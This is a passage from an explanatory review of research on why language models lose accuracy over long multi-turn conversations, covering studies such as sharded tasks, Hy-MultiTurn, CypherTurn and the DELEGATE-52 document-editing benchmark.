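The transcripts suggest that models often answer too soon. On the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model made its first answer attempt in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it made it in the last fifth. The pattern held, with small exceptions, for all 15 models. A model that answers early has to fill the gaps with assumptions, which then remain in the conversation history alongside what the user said.

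Later answers also tend to keep material from earlier ones. On four tasks, the final attempts in SHARDED conversations were 20% to 300% longer than the answers in the single-message conditions. Even correct Python programs were longer, averaging 850 characters in SHARDED and 668 in FULL. Laban and colleagues call this *answer bloat* and attribute it to models failing to remove assumptions that new information has overturned. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the longest replies had the lowest scores.

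In the summary task, models used documents from the middle of the conversation less than those from its beginning and end. Each turn adds new documents, and the citations show which ones the model used. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and only 8% to documents from the second and third turns. The effect could well grow in longer sessions, because more of the history is then in the middle.

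These comparisons are between runs that happened to go differently, so they don't establish causes. Problems that lead models to guess early may also be harder for other reasons. A later training experiment provided a stronger test by making a model wait before answering and measuring whether its scores rose.

### Is the simulated user to blame?

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues offered a different explanation. They argue that guessing early is a sensible strategy, because training rewards helpful answers and discourages evasive ones. A model that lacks details assumes what a typical user would want. They blame a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. The simulated user makes this worse because it never objects to a wrong guess. It just supplies the next fact, which the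 model may take as approval of what it has written so far.

The objection that the simulated user is passive seems fair. A real person given the answer "three hours" might reply that it is wrong because it ignores the melting, whereas the simulated user only mentions that some snowballs melt. Both give the model the same fact, but the person who corrects it explicitly also tells it to start again. Models may therefore repair their answers less often in the experiment than in conversations with attentive people. How closely simulated users resemble real ones is a separate question that needs evidence from people.

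Liu and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap. Their argument uses conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain one thing remains once another is known. If *I* is what the user wants and *C* is the conversation so far, then *H*(*I* | *C*) stays high when users leave out constraints, because *C* doesn't contain the missing information. No model, however capable, can recover that information, so it can only assume that the user wants what an average user would.

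That reasoning works for a user who never supplies the missing details, but the shards in this benchmark together contain everything in the original instruction. The conversation continues until the user has revealed all of them or the model has answered correctly. So when a conversation ends in a wrong answer, *C* contains the same facts as the CONCAT message, with which models score about 95% as well as they do on FULL. Missing information can therefore explain a wrong answer at the second turn, but not one at the end. Liu and colleagues concede most of this later in their paper, where they write that the model usually has the facts and fails to work out how to apply them. On that version of their view, they disagree fairly little with Laban and colleagues.

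One of their figures is also misleading. They reanalyse the scores from the original 15 models and report a constant relative degradation of about 60%, which they take as a sign that all models share the same picture of an average user. But 60% is close to the share of performance that models kept, and they lost about 40%. The share kept isn't very constant either, ranging from 50.5% to 66.1% across models and varying more across tasks. Even a constant loss wouldn't identify its cause, because models could just as easily share a tendency to stick to early answers.

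Their remedy is a second model, the *mediator*, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. Another model writes rules for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with the single-message versions of the same tasks. The mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's SHARDED score from 53.6 to 73.9. Mem0, a system that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them when needed, raised it only to 56.5.

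Liu and colleagues infer that the models struggle to understand the user, not to remember facts. The poor result for Mem0 does suggest that the models hadn't simply lost the facts. But the mediator both collects the scattered requirements into a single message and removes the assistant's earlier replies from the input. One of its rules was to use details "provided exclusively by the user" and ignore what the AI had written. One would expect the same improvement if the trouble came from scattered information and the model's reaction to its own text, so the result doesn't favour the intent explanation over that one.

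The scores still fell sharply when the shards were in a logical order, so an odd sequence doesn't explain the drop.

### Newer models

The original 15 models are now old, but researchers have repeated the comparison with newer ones. Liu and colleagues tested three models on the four right-or-wrong tasks. In September 2026, Li and colleagues published results for five models on all six tasks. Their study is about edited histories, but it begins with this comparison, in which the histories are unedited. The table shows how many points each model lost between FULL and SHARDED.

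| Model | Laban and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 33.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 28.4 | – | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | – | – | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | – | 33.9 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 42.6 | – |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | 16.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | – | 13.7 |

Newer models still score lower when a task is spread over several turns. GPT-5.2 lost more than GPT-4o-mini in the same study, falling from 91.1 to 48.5. (The paper reports a FULL average of 92.7 for GPT-5.2, but its four task scores average 91.1.) In the more recent study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost less than GPT-4o, but still lost well over ten points.

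The columns can't be read as a single trend because the studies used different methods. On the same six tasks, GPT-4o lost 28.4 points in one study and 19.3 in another. Li and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and scored only the last reply instead of stopping at the first correct attempt. Liu and colleagues left out table descriptions and summaries, where scores start low and have less room to fall. Comparisons within a column are safer, but they give mixed evidence on whether newer models are improving.

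Like the earlier work, Li and colleagues found that a model's performance on a task given in one message is a poor guide to how well it performs when the task is spread over a conversation. Of their five models, Grok 4.5 had the highest FULL score but not the smallest drop over several turns. Scores for tool calls and database queries again fell sharply in every model, while scores for summaries were the most stable. The drop on Python and maths varied much more between models.

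### When the earlier turns aren't needed

In a sharded conversation, the model can't do the task without the earlier turns. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case, in which the last message makes sense on its own and the earlier ones only ask about related topics. It takes instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of single-message chat prompts, and places related requests before them to make conversations of up to eight user messages. GPT-4, an older model, wrote the replies to those earlier requests, so the tested model mostly reads text it didn't write.

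Each tested model then answered the last message twice, once with the earlier conversation and once without it. GPT-4.1 judged which of the two answers was better. If the earlier conversation made no difference, each kind of answer should win about half the time.

For nine of the ten models, the answer given after the conversation won less than half the time. Among these nine, the rate was highest for Qwen 3 32B (48.5%), followed by GPT-5.2 (47.6%), while it was 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B. The exception was Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%.

 

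These conversations are episodic, so the explanation by Laban and colleagues would predict little or no harm. One possible reason for the difference is that the judge's scores depend on style and thoroughness, which a test of right and wrong answers doesn't measure. Another is that model judges tend to score longer answers higher, which this comparison doesn't correct for. A second version of the test corrects for length and compares each model's answers with GPT-4's. In that version, GPT-4.1 lost less than one point in the conversation and GPT-5.2 lost a little over one, but GPT-5 Chat still lost 5.0 and Olmo 3.1 32B lost 7.7. Shorter answers may therefore explain some of the apparent harm, but probably not all of it.

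In the length-corrected version, win rates also declined as the conversations grew longer. This is some evidence that length has an effect, which the sharded experiments didn't find, though no conversation exceeded about 4,700 tokens.

Graf and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 10,000 artificial conversations, which raised its win rate against its own single-message answers from 30.1% to 42.9%. This also lowered its scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following by about five points each. Adding conversations at a later training stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, produced a smaller gain but barely lowered those scores.

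### Training a model to wait

In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) came closer to eliminating the gap between single-turn and sharded performance. They reasoned that a model that solves a problem in one message must already have the necessary skill, so it could serve as its own teacher.

Their training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example conversations to hold back while information is missing, ask for specific details when it can tell what they are, and answer once it has enough. In the second, the researchers use two copies of the model on the same problem. The student goes through the sharded conversation, writing its own replies along the way, while the teacher, which is the original model, sees only the bulleted list. At the final turn, when both have all the facts, training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

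The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems, aiming to raise each model's score in SHARDED conversations to its CONCAT score before training. The models reached 92% to 100% of this target. Phi-4, the largest, went from 61.2 to 82.4, with a target of 89.4. Llama-3.1-8B went from 44.7 to 71.7, slightly above its target of 71.5. Llama-3.2-3B also reached its target, but its CONCAT score fell from 60.2 to 52.6, so the training that improved its SHARDED score also reduced its ability to solve problems given in a single message.

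For Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage, in which the model learned to wait, raised the score from 44.7 to 55.6, which supports the idea that early answers cause part of the damage. The second stage added another 16.1 points, but only 4.4 when it used ready-made replies instead of the student's own. The student's practice at answering after its own earlier text seems to have mattered a great deal.

Telling a model to wait was much less effective than training it to wait. A rule in the system prompt against answering before the user had stated every necessary value raised the scores of the two largest models by about seven points and lowered those of the three smaller ones. None of the three other methods without training helped consistently either.

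These results count against the claim by Liu and colleagues that better training alone can't close the gap. Most of the gap closed even though the models learned nothing about individual users and the conversations contained no extra information. The gap seems to result largely from how the models habitually respond, at least for small models and short problems.

Chen and colleagues also found that in 5% to 22% of conversations, depending on the model, the untrained models still hadn't attempted an answer after the user revealed the last shard. The test counts these as failures, although a real user would probably have asked for the answer. The rate was highest for Llama-3.1-8B, whose total gap was about 27 points, so stopping the simulation there may account for much of its loss. Training cut the rate to 3.3% or less.

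The trained models needed only a little further training to do well on database queries and tool calls. Phi-4 rose from 38.5 to 82.2 on database queries, close to its CONCAT score of 85.0. On tool calls it rose from 29.9 to 89.0, well above its CONCAT score of 67.3. Some of that gain came from learning the strict format that the scoring program requires, rather than from handling conversation better.

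The training and the test both use cooperative users who never change their goals. In one check, the simulated user gave false values and corrected them later. Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without the false values. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only 20 problems.

A model can learn to recognise when it has all the information for a maths problem, but there is no such point when planning a weekend in Lisbon. An assistant that waited for every requirement would never suggest a hotel, so it must suggest one and be able to change it if the user later mentions a wheelchair. In open-ended work, learning when to wait may therefore help less than learning to revise an earlier answer.

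## Tests on a supplied conversation history

A tester can check how a model handles an early requirement at turn 45 by supplying the first 44 turns and asking only for the next reply. In some tests of this kind, the model answers questions about a finished conversation. In others, the tester replays a user's messages and lets each model write its own replies, or alters a model's earlier replies to find out whether those replies caused a later failure.

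### Questions about a long conversation

LoCoMo (2024) was an early benchmark for memory over long conversations. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark of 100 much longer conversations, each with 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Language models wrote the conversations from a planned storyline, and people checked the questions. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. Besides recalling facts, a model has to put events in order, notice contradictory statements, follow an instruction from much earlier, and decline to answer when the conversation doesn't contain the answer. For most questions, a model judge scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several small criteria.

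Tavakoli and colleagues object that most earlier benchmarks reached their length by joining short sessions from different users. Suppose a tester places the Lisbon conversation among sessions about tax, football and baking. Only one session mentions a trip, so the model can find the sentence about the wheelchair by looking for the right topic. In one long conversation about the trip, that sentence appears among other guests' needs, rejected hotels and old versions of the budget. The model then has to work out which statements still apply, which is harder than finding the right passage.

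Even models with context windows of a million tokens did substantially worse on BEAM as the conversations grew longer. Each conversation has its own questions, though, so some of the decline may come from harder questions. Tavakoli and colleagues built a memory system that retrieves old passages and keeps notes on important facts. It improved scores by 3.5% to 12.69% on average over the best alternative, depending on the model. This suggests that part of the difficulty is finding and organising facts.

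*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model detects that a user's preferences have changed. The benchmark contains six months of simulated conversation for each of 360 users, averaging about 163,000 tokens per user. Each of its 4,245 questions offers five possible replies to the user's latest message, and the model has to pick the one that best fits the user's current preferences.

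One item is about Mei Ling Chen, who runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September she asks for support after a break-up and says she likes stories and imagery. Over the autumn her restaurant has a fire, she wins a heritage award, and announces a run for city council. By then the simulation has changed her preference from storytelling to step-by-step action plans. In December, the day before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The storytelling reply is wrong because it fits her old preference. The correct reply compares her to the Liberty Bell and gives her a seven-second line to repeat on air.

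When a preference has changed, the wrong options always include the old one, so the test can distinguish a model that never found the old preference from one that found it but failed to update it. When models got these questions wrong, they chose the old preference more than a third of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options.

The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all the questions correctly, and most scored no higher than the 20% expected from guessing. A model that scored 20% may still have learned something from the history, because a model that ignored it would probably score lower. The researchers kept a question only if five models that couldn't see the history all got it wrong, and about 9% of the candidates passed. This filter removes questions that a model could guess, but it also favours questions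 whose correct answer looks implausible without the history.

The example also gives reason to doubt the answers. The supposedly step-by-step reply opens with "Picture the Liberty Bell", as a story might, and running for office doesn't obviously change what a person wants to hear when she is nervous. A model may therefore sometimes get a HorizonBench question wrong because the change was hard to infer, even for a careful reader.

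### Remembering a constraint and acting on it

A model can remember a constraint and still break it. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user mentions at turn 2 that there is cat hair all over the couch. After about forty turns on skincare, television and yoga, the user asks at turn 45 for ten pretty flowers for the home, such as lilies and roses. Lilies can kill cats, and so can some of the flowers a model might suggest instead.

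On a task of this kind, Grok 4.5 recalled the user's cat and identified lilies as toxic to it, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to cats. It would presumably have passed a recall test that asked directly whether the user had a pet. A request for flowers doesn't mention the cat, so the model has to recognise that the cat matters, work out which flowers it rules out, and check all ten suggestions. The assistant in the Lisbon example might also have answered correctly if the woman had asked which guest used a wheelchair.

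Hy-MultiTurn has 209 tasks in Chinese, each a conversation of 12 to 76 turns. The cat example belongs to a group of 34 tasks on hidden constraints. The other five groups have 35 tasks each, and require a model to follow dozens of accumulated formatting rules, keep track of changing values, pick out objects by several attributes, wait to act until certain conditions are met, or work out what a word such as "it" refers to. In one task on changing values, a subscription price falls from 99 to 79, rises to 129 and returns to 99. The model must then give the final prices, including an annual price that depends on the subscription price.

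Ye and colleagues score each reply in two ways. A weighted score gives credit for every requirement the reply meets, and a strict score counts only replies that meet them all. In three of the groups, one decisive mistake, such as recommending a flower that is toxic to cats, reduces both scores to zero. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall results of 22 model configurations, with a weighted score of 77.2% and a strict score of 41.1%. A user who needs a finished document would therefore have to correct most of its replies.

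The ranking depends on the kind of task. GPT-5.5 led on hidden constraints with 71.2%, while Grok 4.5, second overall, scored 48.9%. Grok led on changing values with 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8%. Every configuration scored between 49.8% and 64.8% on tasks that require holding back from an action. One such task lists the formal events that would justify quarantining a batch of medicine. None of them happens, but a manager asks for a table of quarantine actions. The model should decline to fill it in but still report what is known. Extra reasoning raised the overall scores of five model families by 7.1 to 14.0 points but made little difference on tasks of this kind.

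These scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly because they were difficult for models and performance on them varied between models. However, they based the six groups on failures in real conversations and checked them against a separate sample of 1,875 conversations that a filter had marked as likely to contain problems. About a third of those conversations had a failure that fit one of the groups.

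### Replaying the user's messages

In four of the six groups, every model receives the same user messages but writes all the assistant's replies itself. Replay makes models easier to compare, since no model gets a more helpful user than another. It works best when the messages add information or ask for new things without commenting on the last reply. In a typical Hy-MultiTurn task, the user adds rules to a document, chats about something else, then asks for the complete version.

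Because the messages are fixed, replay can't show how well a model responds to a complaint. Fixed multi-turn test cases also become outdated. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models get near-perfect scores on them while still failing in other conversations.

A tester can also supply the assistant's replies, but then no model has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Ye and colleagues measured the difference this makes by giving 17 configurations three kinds of history: one in which each model wrote its own replies, one in which GPT-5.5 wrote them all, and one that kept the user's messages but removed the text of every earlier reply. The table shows the average weighted scores.

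| Task group | Model's own replies | GPT-5.5's replies | User's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden constraints | 44.3 | 53.4 | 41.2 |
| Changing values | 61.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| Holding back from an action | 56.5 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

(For the GPT-5.5 history, the paper gives an overall average of 68.0, but its three groups average 61.5.)

In tests with changing values, models scored about 14 points lower with their own replies in the history than with GPT-5.5's replies or none. Removing their own replies improved scores for 14 of the 17 configurations, and the other three lost half a point or less. Substituting a full set of GPT-5.5's replies helped almost as much, so length can't explain the difference. Ye and colleagues attribute it to outdated values and partial plans in the models' own summaries, which later conflict with the user's corrections. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes reported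 a price that the user had since changed, rose from 50.1 to 73.9 without its own replies.

GPT-5.5's replies helped with hidden constraints for a different reason. When a user mentioned a cat in passing, a strong reply might turn the remark into an explicit rule about pet-safe plants, which a weaker model could then find more easily. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 13.8 with its own history and 54.3 with GPT-5.5's. A supplied history of good replies can therefore include some of the inferences that the tested model is supposed to make itself.

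When given only the user messages, without their own earlier replies, eight configurations did better on hidden constraints and nine did worse, a split that the average does not show. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 48.5 to 69.6, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 35.0 to 16.6. These scores come from a single run with one model judge, so small differences between models may be noise. The gain on changing values is stronger evidence because it is consistent. It means a test with a clean supplied history would overstate how well most of these models track revisions in their own sessions.

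### A correct history compared with the model's own

*CypherTurn* (2026) makes a similar comparison with questions that depend on earlier answers. Models write queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases, which store things and the links between them. A user might ask about some courses, then ask which students are enrolled in those courses, and then ask for the students' average grade. The benchmark has 721 sessions with an average of 8.2 turns. A turn counts as correct only if the model's query returns exactly the same rows and column names as the reference query.

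In the guided condition, the history contains the correct result for every earlier question, whatever the model answered. In the agentic condition, the history contains the model's own queries and results, so an error at one turn can affect the next. The table shows the share of correct turns for five of the 15 models.

| Model | Correct history | Own history | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.7% | 40.2% | 24.5 |
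| GPT-5.5 | 62.5% | 40.1% | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | 43.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 19.9% | 31.4 |
| ERNIE-5.0 | 46.8% | 29.5% | 17.3 |

*Autonomy divergence* is the change in ranking between the two conditions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked fourth with a correct history and first with its own, while Qwen3-235B fell from fifth to near the bottom. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.86 across 14 models but 0.73 among the ten large general-purpose ones. Of the 45 possible pairs among those ten, 11 changed places by more than chance would explain. A test with a correct history therefore separates strong models from weak ones fairly well but is less reliable for choosing among the strong ones.

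With a correct history, the accuracy of the six models stayed level over ten turns. With their own history, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GLM-5 still levelled off, but the accuracy of ERNIE-5.0, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B fell from 36–51% at turn 2 to nearly zero at turn 10. Testing these three models only with correct histories would not have revealed this decline.

*CypherTurn* also reports a *chain error rate*, the chance that a turn is wrong when the previous one was wrong. If a wrong answer counts as being off track, this rate is one minus the repair rate. The median for nine of the large models rose from 0.47 with a correct history to 0.77 with the models' own history, which looks like strong evidence that errors cause more errors.

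Most of that rise, however, would be expected because the models made more errors overall. With a correct history, Claude Opus 4.7 got 35.3% of all turns wrong and 43.4% of the turns that followed an error, a difference of about 8 points. With its own history, the figures were 59.8% and 71.2%, a difference of about 11. Across the nine models, this difference was 1 to 8 points larger with the model's own history than with a correct one. Errors seem to cluster more when models carry their own history, but the increase is much smaller than the rise in the chain error rate. Some clustering would occur anyway, because some sessions are harder than others.

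The two conditions differ in more than the history. With a correct history, the model receives a description of the database at every turn. With its own history, it has to look this information up and has a limited number of actions for the whole session, and any turns left when the actions run out count as wrong. Leaving out those turns changed the large models' scores by at most 6.5 points, and neither keeping the description visible nor allowing more actions closed the gap between the conditions. Three changes to the procedure each moved Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of first place. The benchmark therefore gives stronger evidence that models differ in how much their own histories lower their scores than it gives about which model performs best.

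The comparison also cannot separate a model's reaction to its own text from errors that accumulate in the work. If a model finds the wrong students at turn 3, a sensible query at turn 4 will average the wrong grades, even if the model has no tendency to imitate its earlier mistakes.

### Replay and live conversation in speech

*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks models that listen and speak at the same time, using both replayed and live conversations. For the replays, the researchers played each model one side of 40 recorded human conversations, for up to an hour. In the live sessions, a language model with a synthetic voice talked with each model for up to 20 minutes and responded to what it said.

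Two similar models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, collapsed in the same way in replays and in live sessions. In the replays, both models eventually produced gibberish in every run. Moshi also produced long silences in every run and got stuck repeating itself in 65% of them, while PersonaPlex produced long silences in 85% of runs and repetition in 90%. In the live sessions, the two models produced gibberish in 97.5% to 100% of cases and long silences in 70% to 87.5%. The live sessions were much shorter, so the rates can't be used to tell which condition is harder, but the collapse clearly doesn't depend on having an unresponsive partner.

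To find the cause, Kim and colleagues lengthened the memory window, which in both models holds only about the last four minutes of the conversation. The gibberish then began later, roughly in proportion. It also appeared when the input was only silence, so the content of the conversation couldn't be responsible. Keeping the first memory entry, which the window would normally discard, prevented gibberish in every run.

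Repetition, by contrast, came from the models reacting to their own recent output. When the researchers inserted the word "purple" into that output, the models used it more often over the next 20 seconds, and more insertions had a stronger effect. With the first entry kept and a penalty on recently used words, each kind of failure occurred in no more than 10% of the live sessions.

In this case, the fixes worked both in the replays and with a partner that could respond. But the gibberish depended on how these two speech models discard old memory, and a text model that keeps its whole history wouldn't have the same fault. When a failure depends on what the user says next, replay results may not match live conversation as closely.

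### Replacing the model's earlier replies

The experiments above compare whole histories that differ in several ways. In a more controlled test, Li and colleagues replaced the earlier assistant replies in sharded conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final reply again.

Across 2,973 conversations with five models, this raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). That is about a seventh of what the same models lost on average when the task came in pieces instead of in one message, which suggests that their earlier replies explain only a small part of the loss.

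The average effect of deleting a model's earlier replies was small, but there were large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool calls but fell by 0.133 on Python functions, where an earlier draft may be useful. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149, while the other four models' scores rose. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the deletion corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Software that always deleted earlier replies would therefore help in some conversations and hurt in others.

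Li and colleagues chose 300 conversations for the length-matched version of this test before seeing any of its results, and 264 gave usable ones. The single word "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069, and repeating it to match the original length raised them by 0.068. The gain is larger than in the full set because this is a different sample. The comparison suggests that the content of the replies mattered more than their length. But the conversations were short, and a long run of "Acknowledged" is unusual in a conversation history, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of length in sessions of hundreds of turns.

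### Editing one reply at a time

To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues replaced one reply, kept everything before it, and replayed the user's later messages while the model wrote new replies. They did this only for conversations that had gone badly. On right-or-wrong tasks, this meant that the model succeeded when it received the task in one message but failed when it received the task in pieces. On table descriptions and summaries, it meant that the model's score dropped by at least 0.10. Of the 977 conversations that qualified, the researchers selected 237 by taking up to eight, in a fixed order, for each combination of model and task.

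At least one edit helped in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%). On the right-or-wrong tasks, an edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%). This is the more useful figure, because the other 75 cases come from 80 conversations about tables and summaries, where any increase in the score, however small, counted as help.

Even that figure should be read with caution, because each conversation had several chances to improve. Li and colleagues tried about six edits per conversation, and any change to the history can alter the rest of the conversation. If an arbitrary change had a 10% chance of turning a failure into a success, six changes would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. The researchers compared each edit only with the original run, so they don't know how often a harmless rewording would have had the same effect. They repeated the strongest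 edit from each of 60 conversations twice more. In 43 of those conversations, the edit had the same effect in all three runs, whether it helped, harmed or made no difference.

Choosing failed conversations also makes the edits look better on average, because a score that is already zero on a right-or-wrong task can't fall. The mean gain was 0.148, with 31.5% of edits helping, 57.6% making no difference and 10.8% doing harm. All the harm occurred in the 80 conversations with graded scores, where roughly a third of edits must have lowered the score. The gain of 0.027 from replacing whole histories doesn't have this problem, because that test included conversations that had gone well.

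Of the 151 conversations that an edit improved, 100 had more than one reply whose removal helped, so a failure often didn't depend on a single bad turn. The edited reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to the edit's effect, so a rule such as "forget everything older than five turns" would be a poor way to remove harmful replies.

### Do errors breed more errors?

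An earlier reply can cause problems even if it is correct, for instance by committing the model to a format that no longer suits the task. Sinha and colleagues studied the effect of errors more directly, using the task in which a model keeps a running total. They supplied histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at a later turn.

Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the supplied history rose, even though the model could do the next step correctly from the information it had. When every answer in the history was correct, accuracy was still lower at the later turn than at the first, which is evidence that length has a separate effect. Errors in the history also affected larger models. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected, perhaps because they worked out the next total afresh instead of continuing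 the pattern of earlier answers.

Replacing a reply with "Acknowledged", as Li and colleagues do, removes its mistakes together with its useful content, format and tone, so it is unclear which of these affects later replies. In the running-total task, the histories look alike and differ mainly in how many answers are wrong, so a fall in accuracy is much easier to attribute to the errors. But the task is far simpler than planning a weekend. A wrong total gives no reason to make further mistakes, whereas a hotel on the wrong side of Lisbon may lead an assistant to recommend restaurants near it.

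### Why a replayed user limits the conclusion

These experiments change the assistant's earlier text but keep the model and the user's messages the same, so they show that the text can cause later failures. However, they measure the effect only for a user who would have written the same messages whatever the assistant said. A real user who asked for hotels and got the reply "Acknowledged", for example, would ask again.

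A live user can reduce the effect of a bad reply by questioning it, but can also increase it. The woman planning the weekend might not notice the stairs, tell her guests about the bar and ask for a dinner reservation next door. Her later messages would then assume the bar was suitable, and both her text and the model's own would mislead the model. A replayed conversation with the bar edited out of the model's reply would still contain her request for dinner next door.

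The size of the effect in real sessions also depends on how often models write harmful replies. The 237 conversations can't be used to estimate that rate, since Li and colleagues selected them because they had gone wrong, and neither can histories with a fixed share of planted errors. To measure it, a tester has to let the model and a responsive user continue the conversation and count the errors and corrections as they happen.

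## Long simulated sessions scored as they go

To count errors as they happen, a tester has to decide in advance what the model should keep intact, such as a document, the facts of a story, a standing instruction or a goal. The choice affects how easily a model can recover from an error. A model that breaks an instruction can usually still find it in the conversation history, but a line it drops from a spreadsheet may be lost permanently.

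### A document edited twenty times

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built from reversible edits. For example, a treasurer might ask a model to split a charity's accounts into one file per type of expense, and later to merge the files back into one list in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final list will match the original. The original document serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write a correct answer for each edit.

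The benchmark has 310 work environments from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and cooking. Each contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and another 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edits don't require. An edit followed by its reverse is a *round trip*. The main experiment chains ten round trips, for a total of 20 interactions.

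After each round trip, a program written for that field compares the document with the original and scores it out of 100. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't. The researchers wrote separate programs because general measures, including a model judge, tracked the damage only roughly.

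All 19 models damaged the documents, losing about half the content on average by the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did best, with an average loss of 25%. The table shows seven of the models. Its last column is the score after the first round trip raised to the tenth power, which assumes that every round trip preserves the same share of the document.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Constant-rate prediction for 20 |
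|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 6 |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first round trip. GPT-5 was predicted to finish two points ahead, but Kimi finished nearly 16 points ahead. The predicted scores were too low for all 19 models, by 7 points for GPT-5 and 25 for Kimi. A tester who had seen only the first round trip would therefore have overestimated the damage and picked the worse of the two models.

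The losses continued to slow in longer runs. Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four models, and none had levelled off by the end. GPT-5.4 lost about 20 points in the first ten interactions but only about 1.5 points per ten over the last fifty, ending at 58.7.

These averages fall smoothly, but scores in individual runs drop suddenly. The researchers define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points, and these failures account for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model. Most other round trips return the document almost intact. 45% of GPT-5.4's runs had no critical failure in 20 interactions.

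Critical failures also help explain why GPT-5 fell behind Kimi, though a test of one round trip wouldn't have shown this. On the first round trip, 14.9% of GPT-5's runs had a critical failure, compared with 18.5% of Kimi's. Among runs that had not yet had one, GPT-5's risk rose to about 17.5% per round trip over the next two, while Kimi's fell to about 9.8%.

The average decline in scores could slow even if models don't become more careful as they go. A mix of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern, as in METR's data, and the fields differ greatly in difficulty. Seventeen of the 19 models returned Python files essentially intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields. Edits also repeat because most environments have fewer than ten pairs, and a repeated edit may do less harm to a document it has already damaged.

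Each edit in DELEGATE-52 is a fresh single-turn call in which the model receives only the current documents and one instruction, so there is no long conversation. The decline from the second interaction to the twentieth therefore comes from errors that accumulate in the document, not from a growing conversation history.

The design also makes the model very unlikely to repair its errors. If it drops an expense from the accounts at the third interaction, nothing in the later inputs shows that the expense existed. Laban and colleagues expect that multi-turn conversation would make the damage worse, as it did in the sharding experiments. It might, but the conversation history would also contain the original accounts, and an attentive treasurer might ask about the missing expense.

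Tools for reading, writing and running code didn't help. Four GPT models scored about 6 points lower on average with tools, and GPT-5.4 scored 3 points lower. The researchers used a basic set-up, so the result is weak evidence about polished software that changes only a few lines.

The score measures whether content survives, which is not quite the same as whether the edits were good. A model that does only half of an edit has less to undo afterwards, and a model judge classified about one step in six as only partly executed, so the scores may be slightly too high. They will also become outdated quickly, since GPT-5.4 came out only 16 months after the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which finished at 14.7.

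### The facts of a story

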